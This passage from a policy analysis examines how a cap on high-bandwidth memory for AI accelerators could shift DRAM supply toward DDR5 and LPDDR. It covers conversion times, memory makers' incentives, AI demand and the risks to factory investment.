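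A cap on CoWoS could have a similar effect if it reduced orders for HBM. A limit on EUV machines would instead reduce the supply of ordinary DRAM.

### How long conversion would take

Changing a factory from HBM to DDR5 is easier than the reverse. Patel and colleagues explain that a maker converting DDR5 capacity to HBM mainly has to add machines that make the vertical wires, thin the wafers and form the metal bumps. A maker going back to DDR5 can skip most of these steps and keep using the rest of the line. Samsung's newest DRAM process, called 1c, is used for both HBM4 and ordinary server memory, according to TrendForce.

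The equipment for making vertical wires and stacking dies would mostly stand idle, as would some specialised buildings, such as the HBM packaging plant in Singapore that Micron expects to contribute to supply in 2027. Makers couldn't turn half-finished HBM wafers into DDR5, because the dies have a different layout. A cap that took effect immediately would waste those wafers, so regulators should either let makers finish them or announce the cap in advance.

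Ordinary memory needs its own packaging and testing, which could delay part of the gain. TrendForce reported in September 2026 that makers couldn't supply all the server modules customers wanted, partly because they were short of components and of packaging and testing capacity. If a DRAM wafer takes about three months to pass through the factory, the first extra DDR5 might reach customers four to six months after a maker changed its production plan. Most of the rest might follow within a year.

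Samsung has already shifted capacity from HBM to DDR5 without a cap. *Samsung shifts focus from HBM to DDR5 modules for higher profits*, by Han and Kuo, reports that moving capacity to DDR5 server modules freed around 80,000 wafers a month. That is about 3.6% of world output, if OpenAI's 900,000 wafers were 40%.

### Whether memory makers would hold output back

Most of the cost of making memory is in the factory and its equipment. Once a maker has paid for these, it earns more by running the factory than by leaving it idle, as long as the memory sells for more than the remaining costs of production. Patel, Wang and Xie report that makers have used as little as 50% of their capacity in severe downturns, but customers didn't want the memory then. At late-2026 prices, makers would have a very strong incentive to convert high-bandwidth memory capacity to ordinary memory.

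However, three companies control most of the market, and together they might earn more if none converted. Suppose each has a third of the market, and a 1% rise in price reduces the amount buyers want by 0.5%. If all three increased output by 18.5%, the price would fall by about 29% and their revenue from ordinary memory by 16%. If only one did, the price would fall by about 11% and that company's revenue would rise by 5%. Each company would therefore gain by converting, even though all three would be better off if none did.

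Previous shortages ended when memory makers produced too much, which suggests that they find it hard to limit output collectively. But there were far more makers in the 1990s, and the three that remain have become more cautious about expanding. They also oppose government intervention in the shortage, according to CSIS. A regulator could check whether they were converting their lines by requiring them to report their HBM output and the number of wafers they started for each type of memory.

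### Whether AI companies would take the freed memory

AI companies would have first claim on much of the new DDR5, and cloud companies could take most of the earliest supply, because memory makers are committing much of their capacity in advance. Samsung is putting 60–70% of its memory capacity into binding multi-year agreements (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). SK Hynix has committed more than half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028, and Micron has sold 75% of its 2027 DRAM output. Micron told analysts on a call in June that customers wanted more HBM and other DRAM than these agreements gave them.

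Other buyers could benefit even if AI companies bought some of the new supply. If AI companies' total demand for ordinary memory stayed the same, they would need one less gigabyte from elsewhere for each one they bought from the new supply. Phone and PC makers would be worse off only if the cap raised AI companies' demand for ordinary memory by more than it raised the supply.

Accelerators that use LPDDR could make this happen. By the earlier estimate, replacing each accelerator that the cap prevented with one LPDDR card would require an extra 1.6 to 3.2 GB of LPDDR for each gigabyte of HBM removed. The lower figure assumes that every missing accelerator would have come with a Vera CPU and its LPDDR. If LPDDR takes about as many wafers per gigabyte as DDR5, the possible results are:

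| What AI companies do | Ordinary memory gained by other users per GB of HBM removed |
|---|---|
| Buy no LPDDR cards, and would have used Vera CPUs | 4.6 to 5.6 GB |
| Buy no LPDDR cards, and would not have used Vera CPUs | 3 to 4 GB |
| Replace every accelerator, and would have used Vera CPUs | 1.4 to 2.4 GB |
| Replace every accelerator, and would not have used Vera CPUs | −0.2 to 0.8 GB |

Users other than AI companies would gain memory in nearly every case. They could lose 2.4 GB or more for each gigabyte of HBM removed if AI companies needed two cards to replace each accelerator. But buying that many cards would take over 70% of the world's expected LPDDR supply in 2027, and prices would probably rise enough to stop most of the purchases.

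The table assumes that a cap reduces the number of accelerators, but designers could instead put less HBM on each one. IT之家 notes that with stacks of eight dies instead of twelve, the same number of DRAM dies would supply 50% more GPUs. If they did this, a cap on gigabytes would still free wafers for DDR5, but AI companies would need as much LPDDR and flash for their servers as before.

### Whether makers would build fewer factories

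A cap could instead remove memory makers' most profitable product and with it their reason to build new factories. Naji, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair, writes that HBM brings in more revenue and profit per wafer than ordinary DRAM. HBM has encouraged investment. When Micron raised its planned spending for fiscal 2026 from $18 billion to $20 billion, it said the increase would mainly support HBM and its newest DRAM process.

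But HBM's advantage depends on prices. A wafer yields about a third as many gigabytes of HBM as of DDR5, so HBM brings in more revenue per wafer only if its price per gigabyte is more than about three times as high. TrendForce put it at over four times as high in the second quarter of 2025. By mid-2026, the price of ordinary DRAM had almost caught up with that of HBM3E, according to Creative Strategies' *Memory’s $200B Inflection*. At equal prices, a wafer of HBM brings in about a third as much revenue as a wafer of DDR5, before counting the extra cost of stacking.

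Memory makers have responded to these prices. DIGITIMES's *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels* reports that they were putting spare capacity into server DDR5 while still delivering the HBM they had promised. HBM could regain its margin advantage in 2027 if its prices rise as much as TrendForce expects.

Long contracts also make new factories less risky. Micron's agreements typically run for five years, require customers to pay for the agreed amount even if they don't take it, and often set a minimum price. Micron wants them to cover about half of its revenue. However, the agreements include HBM, and a government cap might release customers from their HBM commitments.

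Ordinary users could be better off even if makers built somewhat fewer factories. Halving HBM production would free 14–17% of all DRAM wafers, so ordinary users would be worse off only if total capacity ended up more than 14–17% below what makers would have built without the cap. For example, if capacity would otherwise have grown by 50% by 2030, users would be worse off only if it grew by less than about 25–30%. This assumes that AI companies would buy no more ordinary memory than before.

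Investment could fall that much if a cap comes at the wrong time. DRAM prices fell by more than 60% after the boom of the early 1990s, and makers that cut investment after later downturns had too little capacity when demand recovered. Wang (2026) reports in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* that investors already fear today's expansion will lead to a glut. In TrendForce's more pessimistic forecast, tighter export controls reduce orders for AI servers and make memory prices fall even further. That supports the view that limiting AI hardware would make memory cheaper, but it also shows how a cap could discourage makers from building the next round of factories.

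### When general computing would benefit

If a cap took effect in early 2027, it would probably leave general computing with more ordinary memory than it would otherwise have. Phone and PC makers could start to see the extra memory by the second half of that year, while supply is still tight, and could see most of the benefit by early 2028. The relief would be partial because AI companies would keep buying ordinary memory for their servers.

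If a cap led memory makers to invest less, the supply of ordinary memory would take years to change. Micron expects the first wafers from its new Idaho factory in mid-2027 and plans to have a second one operating there by the end of 2028. Its first New York factory should supply memory from 2030. Makers would probably finish factories they had already mostly paid for, so a cap imposed in 2027 would have little effect on capacity before about 2029 or 2030. After that, general computing could have more or less memory than without the cap, depending on how much makers had cut back.

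A cap that began in 2028 would offer less relief, because the shortage might already be ending by then. It would also be more likely to turn a fall in prices into a long pause in factory construction. Governments could reduce that risk by announcing the cap's schedule several years ahead, so that memory makers could plan new factories around DDR5 and LPDDR.
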